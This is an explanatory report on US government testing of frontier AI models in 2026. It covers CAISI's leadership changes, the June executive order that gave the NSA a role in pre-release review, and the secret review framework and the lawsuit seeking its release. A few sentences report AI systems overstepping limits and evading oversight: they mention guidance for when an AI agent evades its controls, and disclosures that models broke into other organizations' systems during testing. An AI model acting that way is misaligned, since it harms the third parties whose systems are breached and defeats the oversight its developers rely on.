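In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the centre. He was removed four days later at the White House's request. The White House had realized that he once worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarized in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was then in a dispute with the company, and some officials told the Wall Street Journal that they saw the removal as part of that dispute.

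If the Post's account is right, Burns started work before the White House knew about an obvious item on his résumé. That suggests the White House and Commerce coordinated poorly, a problem officials cited again in October.

Chris Fall replaced Burns within about a week. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, spent three years at MITRE (a non-profit that does research for the government) and then advised Commerce's deputy secretary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He had less background in frontier models than Burns.

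On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By the end of the month the announcement had disappeared from the department's website without explanation.

White House officials had told the centre to take the web page down while they finished the June executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Journal report that Hindustan Times carried. The officials were probably reluctant to let Commerce present itself as the government's tester while they were deciding who should do that job. Removing the page would not by itself have cancelled the agreements, and in July Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) still named all three companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as working with the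 centre.

### The June halt on publishing

Days after Trump signed the June order, which gave much of the review work to security agencies, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The Journal's sources said the instruction applied while the government implemented the order, so officials may have intended it as a pause. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies. But a national-security memo published around the same time named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out.

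The halt was less complete than later coverage suggests. On 17 July, about five weeks after the instruction, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It rated the model equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about six months older, in overall ability, and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, about four months older, in cyber ability. The Kimi K3 report followed within a week.

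In August members of Congress asked why the centre had suddenly stopped making its reports public, and in November Associated Press wrote that it "has stopped publishing its research". Neither complaint quite fits July, when the centre published a model assessment. AP's description fits the autumn better, since NIST's news listings in mid-November showed no newer assessment, though the listings may be incomplete. The centre did release other work in the autumn. In October it and the NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance on what developers should do when an AI agent evades its controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

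Both of the July assessments concerned Chinese models. The administration risks little by publishing unflattering results about a Chinese company, whereas results about an American one could embarrass a company it is negotiating with or point attackers toward a weakness. The public probably lost less from the halt than it might seem, because the centre was already publishing little about American models before June and kept most of what it knew about them among its testers, the developers and other agencies.

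### Fall's departure

Commerce confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning, three months after he took the job. The department gave no public reason, according to Financial Express. Bennet reported that a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. That is believable, since Commerce had needed someone at short notice and Fall already worked there. But the May announcement called him "CAISI Director", without "acting" or "interim", and departments often describe an awkward exit as planned.

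Arvind Raman, an engineer and former dean at Purdue who directs NIST, took over as the centre's acting director. He had reportedly spent the previous weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post, and in early November he was still doing both jobs. An acting director who also runs NIST can keep the tests going, but he has less time to argue for the centre in disputes with the White House or the NSA.

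### Money and staff

The centre receives $10 million a year, according to AP. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million because it included half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. A third of this year's money is therefore temporary. The British institute has several times as much by either figure.

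Neither article gives the centre's staff numbers, but Transformer says the British institute has more than three times as many people. The centre's staff are well regarded, however. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models do what their developers intend.

The centre's staff work with five large American developers, test Chinese models, write guidance and help other agencies. The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models that federal agencies might buy.

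A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed. An earlier discussion draft proposed $100 million. Neither had become law by early December.

### Why companies support it

OpenAI has been the centre's most visible defender. In June it published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre could carry out sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading companies. The Journal's sources said that OpenAI and other companies also met privately with officials and argued for preserving CAISI's power.

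Microsoft gave its reasons in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It argued that combining government expertise with its own experience of running AI systems at large scale would help both sides anticipate risks to national security and public safety, and would build public trust in the technology.

The companies also have reasons to prefer CAISI that they are less likely to publicise. CAISI can't block a release, and it is industry's designated point of contact. The likely alternative is a larger role for security agencies, and analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about national-security officials judging a model too risky and delaying its release. A developer that expects the government to test its models anyway also has good reason to prefer testers it knows.

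Still, that self-interest doesn't explain everything OpenAI asked for. A company that only wanted a weak tester would have little reason to request more responsibilities for it, unless the company expected something stricter to replace the tester.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have also promoted private evaluation firms as outside checks on their companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights non-profit, asked AP what role is left for government testing if companies evaluate themselves and also hire outside evaluators. One answer is that companies do not choose or pay CAISI's staff, whereas they can restrict a private evaluator's access or stop using the firm. They can still refuse to share a model with CAISI, since the agreements are voluntary. CAISI can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers, which most private firms lack.

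### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and to Cairncross. The story, relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, cites a White House official who said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

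A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would have been in April, around the time of Burns's removal. The official had an interest in presenting the arrangement as Lutnick's idea rather than as a loss of his control. But if the date is right, the White House became involved in running the centre well before the June order.

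On 8 November AP reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. This looks like the arrangement The Information reported. The Information relied on serving officials, so the two reports have different sources and partly corroborate each other. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Cairncross left his post later in November, so only Kratsios, of the two named overseers, is still in office.

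Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, worried that treating model safety as a national security issue would bring secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An informal reporting line could also make it harder for Congress to find out who gave an instruction, since White House advisers often refuse to testify.

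Others told AP that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre did lack prominence. Its tests appear to have had little effect on the government's June decisions about Anthropic's models, according to Transformer, although it seems to have tested one of the models days before that model went offline. Decision-makers would find the centre's results harder to overlook if it worked more closely with them.

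The evidence so far favours the critics. Before the October plan became public, White House officials had removed the centre's director, had an announcement taken down and stopped its reports. These interventions affected staff and publicity, and there is no sign that anyone changed a test result. But they show that the White House was willing to overrule the centre while it still had some formal distance from it. There is less evidence of the promised benefits, since a month after the plan was reported, the centre had the same $10 million from Congress and no permanent director.

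The White House could still improve matters by requesting a larger budget or by publishing an assessment that an American company disliked, but neither would protect the centre for long. No statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, so this president or the next can move it, rename it again or tell it to stop work. For that reason, Transformer and several members of Congress support writing those responsibilities into law.

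## How did security officials gain a role in reviewing models?

At the start of April 2026, a developer that wanted the government to examine an unreleased model went to CAISI. By early June, Trump had signed an order that put the NSA director in charge of deciding which models a new government review would cover. The order did not mention CAISI by name. The change began with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

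### What Mythos could do

Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in the major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so there is no patch when an attacker first uses it. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave about 50 organizations, including Amazon and Microsoft, access for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

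Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 270 bugs with the help of Mythos and other models, according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026). They credited much of this to the software they had built around the models to steer the search and filter out false alarms, and they had already found many flaws with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. So Mythos was probably less of a sudden jump than the alarm in Washington suggested. That is not very reassuring, because attackers with good tools could do some of the same work with older models.

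An official told Politico that officials had known about Mythos since February, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*. Bessent feared for the banks. CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, had also lost about a third of its workforce since Trump returned to office. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that officials also worried about AI-enabled attacks before the midterm elections.

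An understanding with Anthropic alone would not have been enough, because officials needed an arrangement that would also cover other companies and future models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) notes that by May OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable as Mythos according to tests by both OpenAI and the British AI Security Institute.

### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

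Commerce could already review models through CAISI's voluntary agreements with five leading developers. But Gold's *'It feels like early COVID'* reports that, according to sources who spoke to CNN, the White House had CAISI delete its May announcement of the newest agreements because it would conflict with the executive order Trump planned to sign.

The Washington Post reported on 11 May that the Office of the National Cyber Director, then led by Sean Cairncross, had proposed a large centre for evaluating new models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials opposed it. One person called the dispute a "knife fight", according to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*.

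The Post's reporters attributed the plan to two people who spoke anonymously because it was not yet public. Several outlets repeated the story, but they cited the Post and did not confirm it themselves. Two days later, an industry source told Axios about a "tug-of-war" over whether testing belonged in Commerce or on the national-security side of government. That is evidence of the dispute, but not of the proposed centre.

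Commerce argued that it had a working system. Insiders told the Post that CAISI had built a robust evaluation process and hired experts with advanced degrees, according to extracts in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). In August, some of CNN's sources still said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. They presumably meant expertise rather than numbers, since CAISI had roughly 30 people.

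The intelligence agencies could offer classified information and hacking experience. Kahn points out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to such information, or the advanced cyber skills found in parts of the security establishment. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so its staff should be good at judging whether a flaw in code can be exploited. Multiple people also told Defense One (2026) that the NSA was already testing Mythos.

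Uren thought intelligence agencies should contribute to the work but not run it. He wrote that companies also worry that models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which the NSA does not specialize in. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, likewise told Defense One that Commerce should have a role. This seems the most sensible position, and CAISI already came close to it by bringing in specialists from other agencies.

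### From a requirement to a request

Officials were also arguing about whether testing should be mandatory. "They're re-litigating everything on AI policy right now," Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council aide, told the Post. An unnamed source said that some people in the intelligence agencies and elsewhere thought it had to be.

Members of the administration had considered a draft that would have required developers to give the government early access, according to Mitchell's sources. Some officials wanted to make review a condition of winning government contracts. That would probably have had a stronger legal basis than a general mandate, since the government has wide discretion over what it buys, but it would have applied only to companies seeking contracts.

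Openly supporting mandatory model reviews became harder after Kevin Hassett drew a backlash for comparing them to drug approval. Within hours, Susie Wiles posted that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Hassett later said on CNBC that nobody was proposing a huge new agency to approve AI models, Axios reported.

Sacks responded differently to Mythos, telling Fox Business that the real issue was Chinese and other models rather than American companies. He said those models would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months or so" and that the country should strengthen its computer systems in the meantime. The July tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 partly support his view, since it could attack a weakly defended network by itself. But if attackers were going to have such tools by autumn, banks and hospitals needed early access to the American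 ones, and the order's supporters wanted the government to help arrange it.

Mitchell reported that by 20 May the draft provided only for voluntary testing, so the people who wanted mandatory testing had lost before Sacks called Trump. Neither the draft nor the signed order specified what the government would do if it judged a model dangerous.

### The cancelled signing

The White House gave companies a draft late on Tuesday 19 May, two days before the planned ceremony, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary system. A senior White House official told Politico that "we did get an agreement from all of them". This claim is hard to reconcile with what happened next, unless "all" meant only the companies officials had negotiated with most closely.

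Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta each spoke to Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. Kahn, citing Politico, writes that Sacks then told Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

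Sacks's call surprised and displeased Bessent and Wiles, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter quoted in *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. Several accounts of Sacks's change of mind seem to come from colleagues who had reason to resent it. Some officials privately researched Sacks's businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation, according to the same report.

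Some of the four people who spoke to Nextgov/FCW for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was delayed because several technology chief executives could not attend. Their absence may have made a delay more attractive, but it does not explain why the text changed, and Trump eventually signed the order in private. He attributed the delay to the order's content, saying that it "could have been a blocker", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

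The order also had support on the right. That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had signed a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing. There is no direct evidence that either changed Trump's mind. The Journal's sources say he signed the order at the urging of Wiles and Bessent.

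### What changed between the drafts

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft that Trump refused to sign. The order he signed on 2 June made only two substantive changes to that draft. It cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

Apart from the number of days, the signed order is practically the same as the earlier draft, including the NSA director's power to designate models. News reports misleadingly called the signed version "scaled-back" or "slimmed-down", which is true only of the number of days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, more accurately called the earlier draft "nearly identical".

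Sacks feared mandatory licensing, but the May draft he objected to already said that the review did not authorize it. He worried about what officials might do in practice or what a future president might write, and no clause in an executive order could have settled either concern.

The new reference to the Commerce Secretary may mean little. The draft named the director of NIST directly, while the signed order consults the secretary "through" that director. The draft used the same wording for the Pentagon and Homeland Security, so a lawyer may simply have changed the Commerce reference to match, though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have insisted on it.

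The shorter review, 30 days instead of 90, matters more. Sources quoted by The Portland Medium said some companies had wanted 14 days, and the commentary on Mondaq describes 30 as a compromise between the security and anti-regulation camps. If American models were six months ahead, as Sacks's remark about Chinese models implied, a full 90-day review would have taken up half the lead, while a 30-day review takes up about a sixth. Developers can keep working on their next model during either review, so these fractions overstate how much of the lead they would lose.

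Early coverage made the draft sound stricter than it was. SiliconANGLE reported that developers would submit models at least 90 days before release. The leaked text instead allowed access for "up to" 90 days before the models went to "other trusted partners", such as companies running critical infrastructure.

Under the longer review, a bank chosen as a trusted partner might have waited three months to start using a model to find flaws in its systems. Bessent wanted the government to see models early, but he also wanted to protect banks, and a shorter review may help by letting them start sooner. The change mainly hurts the testers, who have less time to examine models that can carry out long attacks.

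### Who gained and who lost

The signed order did not follow any agency's reported wishes exactly.

| Office | Position in spring 2026 | Role in the June order |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Already testing Mythos, according to unnamed people | Director designates covered models; NSA helps design the review |
| Treasury | Bessent led much of the response to Mythos | Helps design the review; forms the clearinghouse for software flaws |
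| CISA | Had usually helped lead federal work on software flaws | Helps design the review; consulted on designation |
| National Cyber Director | Reportedly proposed the intelligence centre | Consulted on design and designation |
| Director of National Intelligence | Would have housed that centre | No named role |
| Commerce | Wanted to keep CAISI in the lead | Consulted on design through NIST; not named in the designation process |

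The NSA gained the most. It belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so the intelligence agencies got much of what they wanted without the new centre. Classification strengthens the NSA's position. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a secret threshold may let the government widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

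Treasury's gain was the least expected. CISA and NIST usually lead on software flaws, and a technology industry source told Axios in May, "It's not clear, just objectively speaking, why Treasury is involved." Treasury has reason to care about flaws in banking software, but the clearinghouse it leads also serves hospitals and water companies, so Bessent's leading part in the response to Mythos seems the likelier explanation.

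Mitchell's sources had expected Cairncross's office to write the framework, but the order gave that task to the three departments and required them to consult him. He still had influence in practice. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Kratsios, rather than Lutnick, about the halt to CAISI's publications.

Commerce's formal role shrank the most. The order requires the NSA director to consult several officials before designating a model, none of whom works for Commerce. The designation also depends only on "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements, but the order does not support that testing, which is the gap Uren had warned about.

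### The June memorandum

Days later, Trump also directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in a national-security memorandum, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, published on 8 June). The director's office had no role in the earlier order. The memorandum gave it a place in the government's dealings with developers, though not in the testing centre.

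Companies choose whether to take part in a voluntary review, and developers are probably more willing to share an unreleased model with officials they already know, even though the relationship gives those officials no power to inspect it. Regular contact could also help the FBI learn of an attempted theft before the company submits a model for review, if it ever does.

The memorandum also directed intelligence agencies to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). The NSA planned a new mission centre for AI. The CIA opened an office for corporate partnerships that soon dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The White House had already approved a secret $9 billion request in May for chips so that spy agencies could run the latest models, according to current and former officials cited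 in a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The NSA has a conflict of interest that Commerce does not have to the same degree, because it helps assess how dangerous a model's hacking skills are and also hacks. A software flaw that a bank would want fixed immediately may be useful to the NSA until someone fixes it. The June order asks for restrictions on how the government uses models it receives, and Treasury's clearinghouse is supposed to get flaws patched. These safeguards are reasonable, but outsiders cannot easily check them because the process is classified.

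### Did the security agencies win?

Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay, but "he lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". BGR is a lobbying firm, so it has an interest in what clients think of the order, but the comparison of the texts supports his point. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) also concluded that the core of the plan, including classified review, had survived.

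This is right about which officials judge a model's hacking ability, but less convincing about how much power they have over its developer. Officials who wanted compulsory testing did not get it, and a company can decline to submit a model, or can release one that worries the NSA, without breaking the order. Sacks's general outlook also remained official policy. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied conducting any oversight of AI models, saying this would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

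The licensing clause protects companies less than it appears to, because it only stops officials from using the review section as their legal basis. They can still restrict a model under another law, as they did ten days after Trump signed the order, when they imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Sacks's side had kept a promise that covered only one route to licensing.

The other route ran through Lutnick's Commerce Department, which had lost influence over testing but held the power to take a model off the market. On 18 June, Axios listed Lutnick first among the people running AI policy.

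The argument over testing continued after the order. In August some officials still wanted to route testing through the NSA while others defended CAISI, according to CNN's sources, and people at AI companies were unsure which models the review covered. In October Trump gave the White House's AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

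## How does the pre-release review of 2026 work?

A developer that joins the review lets federal agencies test a model for up to 30 days before it gives the model to "trusted partners", the outside organizations that get early access. Section 3 of the June 2026 order sets out the steps, and a seven-page framework dated 31 July gives the details. The government has refused to release the framework, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who attended White House briefings.

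### The steps in section 3

The order gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the test and the framework. Both were due on 1 August, according to the timetable in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The review begins when a developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. Asking is voluntary, and the order doesn't require a company to tell anyone that it has trained a powerful model.

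The agencies then run a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures the model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored or how close it came to the threshold.

The NSA director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials, none of whom has a veto. The order doesn't make clear whether this "determination" means the threshold, the designation of each model, or both. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the law firm Cooley reads it as covering the designations. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as covering both, and objects that one official sets the standard and also decides which models meet it. The process probably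 works as the Federation describes, since someone has to rule on each model and the order names nobody else. A developer that disagrees cannot appeal, though it can decline to go any further.

If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It may also offer less time, or none. The period comes before the developer's planned release of the model to its other partners, as A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* states. Gold (2026), in *White House to meet with top AI companies*, and several other reports instead described it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's, so a company could release a model to everyone a day after its partners get it, or months later.

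Last, the developer and the government "collaborate" to select the partners. The order doesn't specify which office represents the government or what happens if the two sides disagree. Formally, a developer can reject any partner that officials suggest.

The NSA must maintain its benchmark whether or not companies take part, and it can presumably test any model already on sale. But the order gives it no power to obtain an unreleased model from a developer that refuses. Breaking Defense (2026) was therefore only partly right when it wrote that although most of the system is voluntary, "there's no opting-out of the NSA oversight".

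### An invented model on the calendar

Suppose a company has nearly finished a closed model called Heron and wants to give it to its partners on 1 March 2027. Heron and the dates are invented, and only the 30-day limit comes from the order.

| Date | Event | Who decides | What the developer may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Company asks whether Heron is covered | Company | To ask at all |
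| 11–29 January | Agencies run the benchmark; Heron is over the threshold | NSA director, after consulting others | To supply the model |
| 30 January | Government access begins | Company, by agreement | Access, or the full 30 days |
| 8 February | Company sends in its proposed partners | Company | To add names that officials suggest |
| 24 February | Officials clear most of the names | Not specified in the order | To drop the others |
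| 1 March | Partners receive Heron | Company | A request to wait |
| 15 March | Public release | Company | A request to wait |

Heron reaches the public nine weeks after the first enquiry, although the government's official access lasts 30 days. The company would have spent some of that time on its own tests anyway. But several things could delay the release further, even if no one withholds approval.

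The order gives the NSA director no deadline for deciding whether Heron is covered. It also doesn't specify whether testing before the designation counts toward the 30 days. If officials took until 19 February to decide, the company would have to shorten the access period or delay its launch.

Testers might find on 20 February that Heron could be prompted to attack a power company, and the developer might then retrain it. The order doesn't specify whether the retrained version would count as a new model with a new 30-day period. Officials might also raise questions about half the partner list on 28 February, leaving the developer to launch with the other half or wait.

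Developers may also find it hard to tell when a review is over. People at AI companies told Gold that, as of August, the White House had not designated anyone to lead its dealings with the companies. If the NSA is satisfied but another office still has questions, the developer has to judge whether it is safe to go ahead.

The company can legally release Heron on 1 March whatever officials think, but it would know that Commerce used export controls against two Anthropic models in June. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release plans should allow for the full 30 days.

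### What the August framework adds

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. More than ten companies attended, including Nvidia and Microsoft, according to the Chinese business-news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

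The largest developers had already influenced the text. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent joint comments on a draft. They asked to keep running A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions of a model and compares the results. The White House agreed, as a 30-day wait for every test version would have been unworkable. The concession may let some users try a version of a model before the government has examined it, depending on how the framework defines a test.

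Nobody at the August meeting could scan or photograph the final document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The companies it applies to are therefore working largely from memory, and published accounts of its contents are based on recollection.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported, from several people who had been briefed, that a covered model is closed-source, is state-of-the-art and poses national security risks, and that the last two conditions were not clearly defined. If they remembered correctly, the framework is broader than the order's cyber-only test and might cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen. But the order's benchmark still measures hacking ability, and it isn't clear which agency would test for anything else.

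The same people said that only certain employees could use a model during the review, that it would be stored in high-security environments, and that access would be logged in detail. These precautions are sensible, because criminals and foreign intelligence services would like to steal the government's copy. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part in each review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then evaluate the product people will use, but they would not see the model in the months before, when it can already do damage. Shortly before the meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. A review that starts 30 days before launch would probably have come too late to prevent those break-ins. According to Axios,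 the framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

The review exempts open-weight models. This is hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer can't recall them after release. Officials told companies they were considering extending the review to open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). That would still leave out Chinese developers, who have no reason to volunteer for it. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

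At least one model has been through some form of review. OpenAI's Sam Altman said around the start of September that the company had submitted Astra, then its most powerful model, and he called the process "productive". He also mentioned working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", which suggests that CAISI took part even though the order doesn't name it. The total number of models reviewed is unknown because neither companies nor officials have to disclose a review or its results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

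### Who hears about software flaws

If ten companies use AI to scan the same program, its maintainers may receive ten reports of one bug while a worse one remains unfixed. A list of unfixed bugs is also very useful to an attacker.

Section 2(d) of the order directs Treasury to form a clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep companies from duplicating each other's scans, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to join.

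In July four agencies launched a body called GOLD EAGLE, which appears to be this clearinghouse. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing for the records, says in a court filing, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), that the public saw only a short press release. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* describes a hub that collects vulnerability reports from industry partners and routes them across sectors. GOLD EAGLE relied on statutory protections that were due to expire on 30 September, according to a motion by Protect Democracy (2026). Without protection from lawsuits, a company has little reason to hand over details of its weaknesses.

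The order does not require the agencies to pass results from the model review to the clearinghouse, so a hospital might receive an urgent patch without learning which model found the flaw or whether criminals will have a similar model next month.

CISA deals with the organizations least able to protect themselves, and the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Its binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies. For everyone else, it can issue guidance and "facilitate access" to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It can't compel developers to serve these organizations, and a small hospital may have nobody who knows how to use such a model. CISA is also poorly equipped to help. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, and the White House has proposed cutting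 its budget by a further $700 million.

### The request for the text

On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework or indicated when it might. Protect Democracy had sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Allen (2026) announced the suit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

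On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of the government's letter and its index of the documents. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but The Information, which saw the letter, reported the same refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government appears not to have released any of the records by early December.

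The government's reasons for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with its earlier position. The June order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In the summer, according to TecnoAndroid, a White House spokesperson defended keeping the framework private by saying that unclassified material needn't be available to everyone. Yet in October the government invoked the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. Officials may have classified some or all of the text later, which the rules allow under certain conditions. But they had already shown it to staff from more than ten companies, so it probably wasn't classified then unless everyone present had a security clearance.

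The law also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government says the 60 pages contain no such parts. That is a broad claim, because the framework presumably repeats some of a published order. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the point.

### Can anyone check a secret review?

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council aide, called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter AI rules, wrote on X that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it (Fortune, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology has also asked the White House to publish the rulebook.

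*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, states the objection most fully. An evaluation is supposed to provide a second opinion on a developer's claims. Outsiders who don't know who the evaluators are or what criteria they use can't tell a careful review from a favour to a friendly company. The article accepts that officials should withhold anything that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but argues that they have no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

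Semafor's *View* defends some of the secrecy. It argues that the review's real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, including in offensive hacking, which officials would want to keep private anyway. It also doubts that any test can certify a model as safe, so there may not be much to hide yet.

There are strong reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the NSA would then learn very little from its score. Attackers could also learn from detailed results which model to use and for what. Neither argument applies to the rules on who reviews a model, how long they have and how they choose partners. In July CAISI and its British counterpart published the scores and methods from their tests of Kimi K3 without giving attackers instructions they could use, so the government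 evidently can describe a cyber evaluation in public. If Semafor is right about the review's purpose, the public shouldn't take a completed review as assurance that a model is safe.

### Could officials use the partner list to punish a company?

Early access can be valuable because a bank that gets Heron on 1 March has two weeks to look for security flaws in its systems before everyone else has the same tool. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* warned in June that the government's role in choosing partners could favour companies on the administration's side.

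The best evidence of how officials choose partners is the index the government had to produce in the lawsuit. It lists 28 messages to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The names came from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office. Officials had therefore started clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished. The National Cyber Director also had a central part in the process, although the order only requires others to consult the Director.

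Developers apparently supply the names, which limits how far officials can steer access toward their friends. But "cleared" implies that officials can also reject names, a power that the order's word "collaborate" hardly suggests. There is no public evidence that they have rejected a company for political reasons, though such evidence would be hard to find because a rejected bank might never learn that it had been on a list.

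The government also argues that the lists are confidential commercial information. This is reasonable, since few developers want rivals to see who their customers are. But officials could publish the criteria for approving a customer without naming anyone.

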